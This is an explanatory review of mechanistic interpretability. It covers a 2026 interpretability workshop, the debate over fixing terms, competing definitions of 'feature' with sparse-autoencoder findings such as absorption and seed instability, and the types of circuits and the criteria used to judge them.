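The Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) in Los Angeles hosted the meeting *Foundations of Interpretability* from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The organisers were Been Kim of Google DeepMind, the statistician Marina Meila, Alexander Oldenziel of the funder Coefficient Giving, and the mathematician Terence Tao. They invited researchers from mathematics, theoretical computer science, physics, machine learning and human-computer interaction, and listed "proposed formalizations of the goals of the field" among the possible subjects. They also warned that an untrained model can produce explanations that look compelling but are uninformative.

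Several speakers addressed what an explanation is. Kutyniok (2026), in *From Mathematical Guarantees to Computational Limits of AI Interpretability*, asked which properties an explanation should satisfy, and how far anyone can compute or verify them. She answered in part that what can be computed depends on the type of computer, because analog and digital computation have different limits. Christiano (2026), in *Explaining computational phenomena*, presented a formal version of the conjecture that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He argued from the history of mathematics that such explanations might also be efficient to find. The two positions are compatible, since a general limit on computation doesn't rule out finding explanations in particular cases, but they suggest different expectations about how much of a network people will be able to explain.

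Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, proposed a target that researchers can measure. He studies tiny models trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The usual way to estimate such a model's loss (its average error over all inputs) is to run it on $N$ random inputs and take the average. The typical error of this estimate is

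$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss from one input to another. With 10,000 inputs, the error is about $\sigma/100$. Hilton's target is to estimate the loss by deduction, without sampling any inputs, and to be at least as accurate as the sampling method for the same amount of computation. In this example, a researcher would have to calculate the loss to within about $\sigma/100$ using no more computation than 10,000 runs of the model.

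Two people who disagree about what "complete understanding" means can still agree on whether a calculation met this target, so the target is unusually useful as common ground. It is hard to meet even for Hilton's models, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters. A calculation could also meet it without giving a person any clear idea of the algorithm, so Hilton seems right to call it an intermediate target.

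Other speakers had different priorities. In *Interpretability*, Batson (2026) compared trained networks to biological systems, which are full of accidents of their evolution. His team at Anthropic has matched some of the phenomena it found to specific vectors and matrices, but he said the field lacks a strong theory of how data, model and training produce these structures. In *Creating and detecting subliminal learning effects on demand*, Potts (2026) argued for starting with the training data. He studied cases where a language model picks up a behaviour from seemingly unrelated examples. In *Neural network interpretability*, Tegmark (2026) discussed getting AI systems to export what they have learned as code that a computer can formally verify. In *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) proposed a mathematical model of why different networks, and people, form similar concepts.

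The meeting produced recorded talks and their abstracts. The last talk was *Reflections on the workshop* (Tao, 2026), which its abstract describes as reflections on the event and "some personal thoughts" rather than a joint statement.

### How "Open Problems" was made

Joint papers are the other main way researchers have tried to build common ground. An early attempt, Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), summarised discussions between researchers at Conjecture (an AI safety company), Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, and some independent researchers. It names no university among the participating organisations. The Conjecture team wrote that the summary reflected its own perspective and understanding, and that it was neither a review of past work nor a research agenda.

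*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* drew on a broader group of about 30 researchers from 18 organisations, including MIT, Northeastern, Harvard, Tel Aviv University, the startup Goodfire and the evaluation organisation METR. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined their views into one review on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Sharkey and colleagues published it in September 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. They divide the field's problems into those with its methods, those in applying the methods to particular goals, and social and technical problems, including the influence of private companies on research.

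The paper comes with a notice that its views don't necessarily reflect those of any individual author or institution. This is sensible with so many authors, but it limits what a reader can infer from the author list. The paper is good evidence that people from many organisations consider a problem worth working on, but not that all 30 authors, or even most of them, accept a particular sentence. The authors didn't publish a vote on each claim, which would have shown where they disagreed. Peer review doesn't show this either, because reviewers don't poll the authors.

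Researchers can also agree on a list of open problems more easily than on a list of answers. Someone who thinks features are directions in activation space and someone who doubts that features exist can co-author a paper that calls the nature of features an open question. Their agreement helps newcomers decide what to work on and funders decide what to fund, but the two can still mean different things by "feature".

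Some of the same people worked on the paper and the workshops. Geva, Geiger and Tegmark, who organised the Vienna workshop, co-wrote the paper, as did Bau, who helped start NEMI. If the paper and a workshop's call list the same problems, that may only be because some of the same people wrote both. But people who work on both can also carry ideas between them, which may be more useful than independence if the aim is a common agenda.

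*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complex one, and proposes it as a common language for the field's methods. A paper like this can be far more precise than a synthesis of 30 people's views, because only its 11 authors have to agree. The theory will become a common language only if other researchers choose to use it.

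### Why the meetings have not fixed terms

Workshops at machine-learning conferences are designed for discussion rather than for settling terminology. NeurIPS (2025) describes them in its call for proposals as an "informal, dynamic venue for in-person discussion of work in progress and future directions", and says that good ones have helped to "crystallize common problems". The Vienna workshop did well by this standard, because it stated the problem of inconsistent terminology clearly and attracted papers about validation.

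The workshop format makes it hard to turn discussion into shared definitions. A panellist's concession may go unrecorded, and an audience that agrees with a definition may have no way to adopt it. Researchers can change the terms in a non-archival paper before publishing it elsewhere, so the workshop version may not reflect what they now mean. No body is responsible for writing down a definition, collecting objections and issuing a revised version.

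A workshop series can't easily become such a body either, because it has no guaranteed future. ICML (2026) says that its selection committee decided case by case whether to accept another edition of an existing workshop or let a new group run one on the same topic. The committee admits that some of its decisions were subjective and reflected personal taste. An organiser who promised to maintain a glossary for five years would have to host it somewhere other than the workshop.

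Workshops can still have effects that take years to appear. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) traces a position paper at ICML 2026 back to a workshop on explainable AI that he and five others organised more than two years earlier, at NeurIPS 2023. It is therefore too early to conclude that the 2026 meetings produced nothing, though a position paper can't oblige anyone to adopt its recommendations.

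### What a vote did for astronomy

Astronomers have shown that an expert meeting can settle the definition of a term. In August 2006, members of the International Astronomical Union at its general assembly in Prague voted on what counts as a planet in the solar system. Their resolution requires a planet to orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the third condition, so the vote made it a dwarf planet.

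Unlike interpretability researchers, the astronomers had a permanent organisation with members and a written text to vote on, and other astronomers already accepted their role in naming things. The vote gave textbooks and catalogues a single official usage, but it didn't end the argument. Only a few hundred of the union's roughly 9,000 members voted, and some planetary scientists still reject the third condition. They say it is vague and makes an object's status as a planet depend on its surroundings rather than on what it is like.

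It also mattered that astronomers broadly agreed on the facts. They could measure Pluto's orbit and size, and nobody doubted that it existed, so they only had to decide how to classify objects they could all observe. Interpretability researchers who disagree about features often disagree about whether the word refers to anything in the network, which a vote can't settle.

### The case for leaving terms open

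The best argument against fixing definitions now is that the field's current concepts may be wrong. The Vienna organisers themselves asked whether circuits and features are "even the right way to think about models". If they aren't, an official definition would encourage people to keep looking for the wrong thing, and benchmarks built on it would reward them for finding it. Batson's remark that the field has no strong theory of where the structures in networks come from also supports waiting. In many sciences, good definitions came after a theory had shown which distinctions mattered.

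If a committee had met in 2023, when sparse autoencoders were new and promising, it might well have defined a feature as a unit that one finds. That official definition would have made it harder to distinguish features from latents.

Researchers lose time when terms have no settled definition, as they did in the dispute over group-operation networks. Newcomers also lose time whenever they read two papers on "circuits" and have to guess whether the word means the same thing in both.

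Researchers can avoid much of this problem without voting on shared definitions. Williams and colleagues argue that philosophy can help by clearing up conceptual confusion and scrutinising assumptions, and neither requires everyone to choose the same meaning. An author can state which sense of "circuit" a paper uses and what result would show that a proposed circuit is wrong. A group could also publish dated working definitions and revise them as evidence comes in. Uncertainty about what features and circuits are is a good reason to keep several definitions in use, but authors should still state which one they are using.

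## What a feature is

Authors probably need to define "feature" more than any other word. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers sometimes use it for a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or positive sentiment in a text. They call the part of the network the vehicle and the property its content. At least seven definitions are in use, so two papers can correctly report different numbers of features in the same layer.

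### Seven definitions

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define features as "interpretable properties of the input computed by the model". "Written in French" is a feature in this sense if the model computes it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* uses a similar definition for models of proteins. The word "interpretable" limits the definition to what people can understand rather than everything the model represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and might rely on a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. But without the word, any function of the input would count, and "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". Keeping the word is also reasonable because an explanation is useful only if people understand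 its parts.

The oldest candidate for a feature is the individual neuron. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka still treat one neuron per feature as the ideal, and some neurons in image classifiers do respond cleanly to one thing, such as curves. The obvious objection is that other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A less obvious objection is that the residual stream has no natural axes. Setting normalisation aside, an engineer could rotate every vector that enters the stream and undo the rotation wherever a later component reads it. This would change what each number in the stream responds to without changing the model's outputs. The axes do matter in feed-forward blocks, because a function like ReLU acts on each number separately. Someone who favours neurons can restrict the definition to those layers, although features needn't line up with the axes even there.

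Other researchers define a feature as a direction in activation space. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses this definition but requires the direction to correspond to an interpretable concept. The definition works even when neurons are polysemantic, but it assumes that networks represent concepts linearly, which is disputed.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature" to mean an SAE latent. Features in this sense certainly exist and are easy to count, and how they relate to human concepts is left as a question for research. The drawback is that the researcher chooses the number of features before training. This does no harm as long as "feature" refers only to the SAE's output and researchers support any claim about the model with separate evidence.

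*Toy Models of Superposition* considers several definitions and works with one that treats a feature as a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists this as an alternative to its main definition. The definition allows for features that people don't understand and presumably excludes "cat plus car". But it is slightly circular, as Elhage and colleagues admit, and it helps only with features that already have their own neurons. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in many vision models above a certain size. If researchers have seen a feature only in superposition, they don't have the larger network they would need to check whether it gets a neuron. Elhage and colleagues expect that, if some features matter more than others, any given feature would get a neuron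 in a large enough network, though even very large networks might keep many other features in superposition.

Researchers who compare interpretability to decompiling a program often use "feature" to mean a computational primitive, a basic variable in the algorithm that the network runs. Bereska and Gavves's main definition is similar: a feature is a unit of representation that can't be split into simpler independent factors. However, there may be no single correct description of the algorithm a network runs. For example, a model that recognises sixteen objects, made from four shapes in four colours, might use eight variables, one for each shape and each colour, or sixteen, one for each object. Both descriptions can predict its answers perfectly. Researchers can sometimes decide between them by intervening on the network, for instance by changing only its representation of colour and checking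 whether the answer changes correctly for every shape. The convincing examples of primitives so far come mostly from small networks trained on algorithmic tasks.

The last definition comes from causal modelling, where a feature is a variable that someone could change while leaving the others alone. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that causal representation learning, which tries to recover the hidden causes of data, assumes that such variables exist and generated the data. Causal abstraction also uses variables, but places them in a simple model of the network's own algorithm. A language model doesn't come with a list of its true variables, so the assumption made in causal representation learning may be false. And if the sentiment and topic of the training texts always change together, no method can recover them separately from those texts. Joshi and colleagues reply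 that researchers should claim only the distinctions their data and interventions can support, and needn't assume there is one true list of variables.

### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows how far the counts can differ. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that the best way to fit three equally important and equally sparse features into two dimensions is an equilateral triangle. Each direction then lies 120 degrees from the other two:

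$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two of the three directions is cos 120°, or −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the activation is $(1, 0)$ and the readings along them are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. After a ReLU, only the reading for feature 1 remains.

If the two axes are neurons, there are two features under the neuron definition. Neither neuron is clean. The first reads 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three properties, and the second reads 0, 0.87 and −0.87. Under the direction definition there are three features. Elhage and colleagues also define the share of a dimension that a feature gets, which for directions of length 1 is

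$$D_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25 + 0.25} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Three features with two thirds of a dimension each fill the two dimensions.

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on these activations, and features 1 and 2 are sometimes active together. Their sum is $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, which also has length 1. A dictionary with three directions needs two coefficients of 1 to rebuild it, so the sparsity penalty is $2\alpha$. Adding a fourth direction along the sum reduces this to one coefficient of 1 and a penalty of $\alpha$. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favours the fourth direction if the dictionary has room for it. A dictionary with six directions can include the original three and one for each pair, so there are six features if a feature is an SAE latent.

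The geometry alone doesn't determine which directions are basic. The six directions form two triangles, and each direction in one triangle is the sum of two directions in the other. A researcher who saw only the activations could just as well treat the pairs as basic and the original properties as combinations. This exact symmetry is special to three directions in a plane, but geometry alone doesn't settle the question in other cases either. The answer depends on how often each combination occurs in the data and what the rest of the network does with it.

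### Circles and the linear representation hypothesis

The view that features are directions depends on the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* divides it into two claims. One is decomposability, which means that researchers can describe activations in terms of features they can understand independently of one another. The other is linearity, which means that each feature has a direction $W_i$ and the network represents several features at once by adding them:

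$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Here $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The features may be complicated functions of the text, since only the step from features to activations has to be linear. A linear code is useful in a network because a neuron can pick out a direction in one step, while a non-linear code would take several layers to unpack. Bereska and Gavves also point to the success of linear probes, steering, and arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

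The best-known exception to the idea that features are single directions comes from Engels and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models represent days of the week and months of the year in circles. They confirmed by intervention that the models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Saturday. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, they are about 51 degrees apart, and adding two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees, which takes Saturday to Monday. A single direction can't represent this. Along the axis through Monday, for example, Tuesday and Sunday both have the coordinate 0.62, so they can't be distinguished.

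Bereska and Gavves call this a clear and convincing proof that non-linear, multi-dimensional representations exist. It refutes the claim that every feature is one direction. It is less of a problem for linearity itself, because two linear readings, one along each axis of the circle, together identify the day. But the circle can't be split into two single-direction features, since neither reading means much without the other. A natural fix is to let a feature have more than one dimension. Joshi and colleagues, for example, define a feature as a subspace, which can be a line, a plane or something larger.

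Apparent exceptions can also disappear when researchers describe the features differently. Bereska and Gavves recount that researchers studying a model trained on the board game Othello at first needed a non-linear probe to read which squares held black or white pieces. Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe was enough if it looked for the current player's pieces and the opponent's. Converting this to black and white takes a non-linear step because a piece's colour also depends on whose turn it is. *Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges that whether a representation is linear depends on how the features are defined. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, so researchers should specify the features before testing it.

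| Definition of a feature | Three directions in a plane | Days of the week on a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Property of the input | 3 | 7, or 1 if the property is "which day" |
| Neuron | 2 | 2, if the axes are neurons |
| Direction | 3 | 2 axes, or 7 directions |
| SAE latent | 3, 4, 6 or more | Depends on the dictionary |
| Own neuron in a larger network | Probably 3 | Unknown |
| Computational primitive | Depends on later layers | 1 |
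| Causal variable | Depends on the causal model | 1, with seven values |

### Splitting and absorption

If SAEs find features that are already in the model, the results shouldn't depend much on dictionary size or training details. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A is for Absorption* with an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. They prompted Google's Gemma-2-2B with lines like "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the residual stream at "dog". Then they trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the SAE latent closest to each probe.

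Chanin and colleagues observed feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes two or more in a larger one. An SAE with about 16,000 latents had two latents for the letter L, one active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on words starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, because both latents are easy to recognise and either level of detail may be useful, depending on the purpose. But splitting means that the number of features depends on the dictionary.

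They also found a problem they named feature absorption. Latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cases it detects, was 0.81 out of 1. Yet it was inactive on the word "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead. It also contained a little of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was only 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But it was about five times as active, so it added roughly as much of the direction to the residual stream.

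Setting latent 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the latent along the probe direction, setting the rest to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carried the information about the letter.

They traced the cause in a toy model with four known features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. Then they made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, just as a feature for the word "short" occurs only on words that start with S. The latent for feature 0 stayed inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed in the direction of the two features' sum.

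The sparsity penalty explains this. With two separate latents at strength 1, the penalty is $2\alpha$. The sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1 has length $\sqrt{2}$, so a single latent along that sum gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about $1.41\alpha$. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

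Absorption is therefore a clear case of a unit created by the method. The model uses a real property, "starts with S", but the penalty produces a latent for "starts with S, except for 'short'". Lan and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims a latent represents a concept check how many real cases the latent misses, and use interventions to rule out absorption as the cause of those misses.

### Repeating the training

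Another way to test whether features are found or made is to train the same SAE twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed that set the starting weights differed.

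The latents in an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active, and once for the decoder directions, which rebuild the activation. They called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. That allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, which is wide for two supposedly identical features but much smaller than the typical angle between random directions in hundreds of dimensions.

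By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. After Paulo and Belrose trained seven more, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared 30%. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

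Overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with the older absolute-value penalty than for those that keep only the largest coefficients. Earlier papers had reported over 90% overlap for smaller SAEs with that penalty on GPT-2. Stability doesn't prove that a latent is correct, because SAEs with different seeds could learn the same distorted latent if absorption follows from the loss itself, as it does in Chanin and colleagues' toy model.

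Two papers could also report different levels of agreement for the same pair of SAEs because they use different measures. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adopts Paulo and Belrose's strict test but also reports the fraction of latents whose decoder direction has a similarity above 0.7 with its closest match in the other SAE. The second test is looser because it ignores the encoder and lets several latents share a closest match.

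Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that don't break down further. They tested completeness by "stitching", which means inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE improves, its list was incomplete. To test whether latents break down further, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Many latents of the larger SAEs were combinations of latents from a smaller one, much as the directions for pairs in the triangle are sums of the original three. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should either look for canonical units by other means or choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

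Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than as a list of what the model uses. More recent work suggests that the divisions aren't arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained SAE, across several models, dictionary sizes and SAE designs. Stable latents contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But across training runs, groups of unstable latents came from the same low-dimensional subspaces, which the SAEs divided differently.

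The circle of weekdays illustrates how this can happen. One SAE might cover the circle's plane with five directions and another with seven. Few of the directions would match, even though both SAEs had found the same plane. Paulo and Belrose suggested that different seeds might lead to different linear approximations of non-linear features. If this is right, the subspace is a better candidate for the feature than the latent is.

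### Networks and dictionaries with nothing to find

A stricter check is to apply the method where there should be nothing to find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Joshi and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that automatic descriptions of latents can score highly even for random structure.

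This result shows that a good description of a latent is weak evidence that the model has learned something, but not that the latents of trained models are meaningless. A transformer with random weights still gives each token its own vector, so its activations reflect the text, and a latent that responds to one word can get an excellent description. To claim that a trained model has learned something, researchers need to show that it does better than the random one.

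*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. It compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose directions or pattern of activity were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability (the trained ones scored 0.90), 0.69 for probing with a few latents (trained, 0.72) and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour (trained, 0.72).

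They also built artificial data with known features, so the features an SAE finds can be checked directly. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may be harder or easier than the activations of a real model, so the 7–9% shouldn't be read as an estimate for language models. But the result does show that an SAE can reconstruct data well while missing most of the true features, as one would expect from the triangle.

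### Why the definitions coexist

Researchers need features for different purposes, so none of these experiments can make them agree on a definition. Someone monitoring a model for deception wants a unit that responds to every case of it, so the right starting point is to define a feature as a property of the input. A probe may be a better tool than an SAE for this, since no SAE in Chanin and colleagues' study detected first letters as well as their probes did. A researcher reconstructing an algorithm needs its variables, whether or not they have a simple description. For exploring an unfamiliar model, a long list of latents is useful even if training with another seed would have produced a different list.

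Some definitions also assume answers to open questions. If features are directions by definition, the weekday circle can't be a feature, and if they are SAE latents, asking whether SAEs find features makes no sense. The definitions based on properties and variables don't specify a geometry, so they leave both questions open. Joshi and colleagues think the ambiguity reflects a real disagreement about the level at which to study networks. Elhage and colleagues weren't strongly attached to the definition they used and warned against settling on one too early.

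Barez and colleagues offer a compromise that combines vehicle and content. They define a feature, for a given concept, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. The structure could be a direction, a circle or something else, and it may be only one of several representations of the concept. This definition excludes features that people don't yet understand, because a researcher has to name the concept first. It also sets no threshold for prediction, so it doesn't specify whether latent 6510, which predicts "starts with S" fairly well but misses "short", predicts well enough to count.

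### Reserving "latent" for what a method outputs

The simplest proposal is to call the units of an SAE "latents" and keep "feature" for whatever the model represents, but usage is still mixed. Chanin et al. and Leask et al. mostly distinguish the two terms, Paulo and Belrose use both for SAE units, and Gerasimov et al. call latents stable or unstable "features".

Some findings are hard to state without distinguishing features from latents. In the case of "short", the feature is present but its latent is inactive. If the latent were the feature, that sentence would contradict itself, and the SAE's failure would look like a fact about the model. Using one word for both also makes the results on seeds easier to misread. "Two SAEs learned different features" could suggest that the model's representations are unstable, even though the model was the same in both runs.

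Using separate words won't settle what a feature is, and it doesn't account for probe directions and steering vectors, which are also products of a method. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* shows that an author can call the units features without confusion by defining the term technically at the start, but a reader who sees a single sentence elsewhere will have missed the definition.

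"Latent" also clashes with its use in causal representation learning, where it means the hidden variables that actually generated the data. That is nearly the opposite of an SAE unit, which may not correspond to anything real. Writing "SAE latent" in full avoids the confusion.

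## What a circuit is and when it explains a behaviour

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one behaviour. Researchers look for circuits to explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, which a list of features doesn't do. They describe a circuit as a graph whose nodes are pieces of the network and whose edges are connections between them. They disagree about what should count as a node or an edge, how to show that a circuit is right, and whether a behaviour has only one right circuit.

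### Five kinds of circuit

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The paper studies the image classifier InceptionV1 and usually treats single neurons as the features. In one example, a 5×5 grid of weights connects a simple curve detector to a more sophisticated one in a later layer. Each weight corresponds to a relative position in the image, and the large positive weights form a curve. The later neuron is therefore most active when the earlier one detects pieces of curve that join up. Olah and colleagues checked their understanding by setting the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

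This works best when each neuron has one meaning. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them combines 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used much larger pieces. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification. Their nodes are attention heads at particular token positions, and an edge means that one head's output affects another head. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this information to make the "name mover" heads attend less to "John", so that these heads copy "Mary" to the output. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads but only 1.1%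 of the possible nodes, because each head counts only at certain positions.

This circuit includes no feed-forward blocks, but the model can't do the task when all the feed-forward blocks after the first layer are removed. The circuit explains how attention heads pass names along, but not what the feed-forward blocks contribute.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) objected that heads and neurons are polysemantic and hard to interpret. They instead used SAE latents as nodes, and edges that estimate how strongly one latent affects the output through another. With these smaller nodes, a person could look through the latents that a text classifier relied on and remove the irrelevant ones, which made the classifier generalise better. But these circuits inherit the problems of SAEs. For instance, if a latent for "starts with S" is inactive on "short", it will be missing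 from a circuit for spelling that word.

Anthropic's attribution graphs are a step further removed from the original network. For *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues built a "replacement model" that replaces the feed-forward blocks with a more interpretable component, a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, a transcoder has a large dictionary of rarely active latents, but researchers train it to imitate the feed-forward blocks rather than to reconstruct activations. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention shares and the normalisation fixed, which makes the connections between latents linear. An edge in the graph is the direct effect of one node on another. According to the documentation of *circuit-tracer*, a software library for the method, the nodes are active latents, input tokens, output logits and "error nodes", which represent what the transcoder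 fails to reproduce.

An attribution graph covers one prompt, and it can't explain why a head attends where it does, because the method holds the attention shares fixed. The graph also describes the replacement model, so researchers still have to check it against the original. The library lets them set a latent to a chosen value and see whether the original model's output changes as the graph predicts.

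In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argued that circuits built on learned latents hide complex computations that researchers only partly understand, and so may reflect the choice of latents as well as the model. They trained small models in which most weights are zero, rather than looking for better units in an ordinary model. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each node in their circuits is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a component reads or writes one number in the residual stream, and each edge is one non-zero weight.

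One of their circuits closes a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections are used for other behaviours.

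Weight-sparse transformers are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of their non-zero weights are individually interpretable, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. But the same weight can contribute differently to several circuits, so even an edge made of a single weight may not have one meaning.

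| Kind of circuit | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Features and weights | Neurons or other directions | Weights |
| Subgraph of attention heads | Heads at particular token positions | Effects of one head's output on another head |
| Sparse feature circuit | SAE latents | Estimated effects on the output through another latent |
| Attribution graph | Transcoder latents, input tokens, output logits, error nodes | Direct effects in the replacement model, for one prompt |
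| Weight-sparse circuit | Neurons, attention channels, reads and writes of the residual stream | Non-zero weights |

The sizes of these circuits can't be compared by counting their parts. A head in GPT-2 small contains nearly 200,000 weights, so a circuit of 26 heads is far larger than the 12-node circuit for quotation marks. The word "circuit" is also ambiguous. *What is a circuit?*, a question on an online forum, describes two meanings. A circuit can be a subgraph that researchers find by ablating parts of a network, or a sequence of operations on features. Someone who finds a set of important heads has a circuit in the first sense, but still has to work out what the heads compute to have one in the second.

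### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. To apply them, a researcher must run a circuit $C$ separately from the rest of the model $M$. Wang and colleagues do this with mean ablation, which means running the whole model but replacing the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences. These sentences contain three different names, with none repeated, so the average keeps the grammar but not the information about which name appears twice.

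Let $F(C)$ be the score of the circuit, which here is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many prompts. Faithfulness requires the circuit to score about as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

GPT-2 small scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, which means that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's score.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They called these "backup" heads. A circuit without them would wrongly predict that the model fails once the name movers are gone. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar after the same damage to both. For every set $K$ of nodes in the circuit, this gap should be small:

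$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

The symbol $\setminus$ means "without", so $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with the nodes in $K$ knocked out.

Minimality requires that the circuit contain no useless nodes. For every node $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other nodes for which this difference is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

In words, removing $v$ must matter at least once some other nodes are gone.

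### Two interchangeable parts

Suppose a model has two parts, A and B, and either one is enough for a score of 10. Removing both reduces the score to 0.

| Parts left in the model | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 10 |
| A only | 10 |
| B only | 10 |
| Neither | 0 |

The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, since |10 − 10| = 0, but it is incomplete. A researcher can show this by removing $K$ = {A} from both the circuit and the model. The circuit then has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 10, so the gap is 10, the largest possible.

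The circuit {A, B} is faithful and complete, because it is the whole model. It is also minimal under Wang and colleagues' definition. A passes the minimality test with $K$ = {B}, because removing A after B has been removed takes the score from 10 to 0. The same argument works for B. A third part that never affected the score would fail the test, because removing it would not change the score for any choice of $K$.

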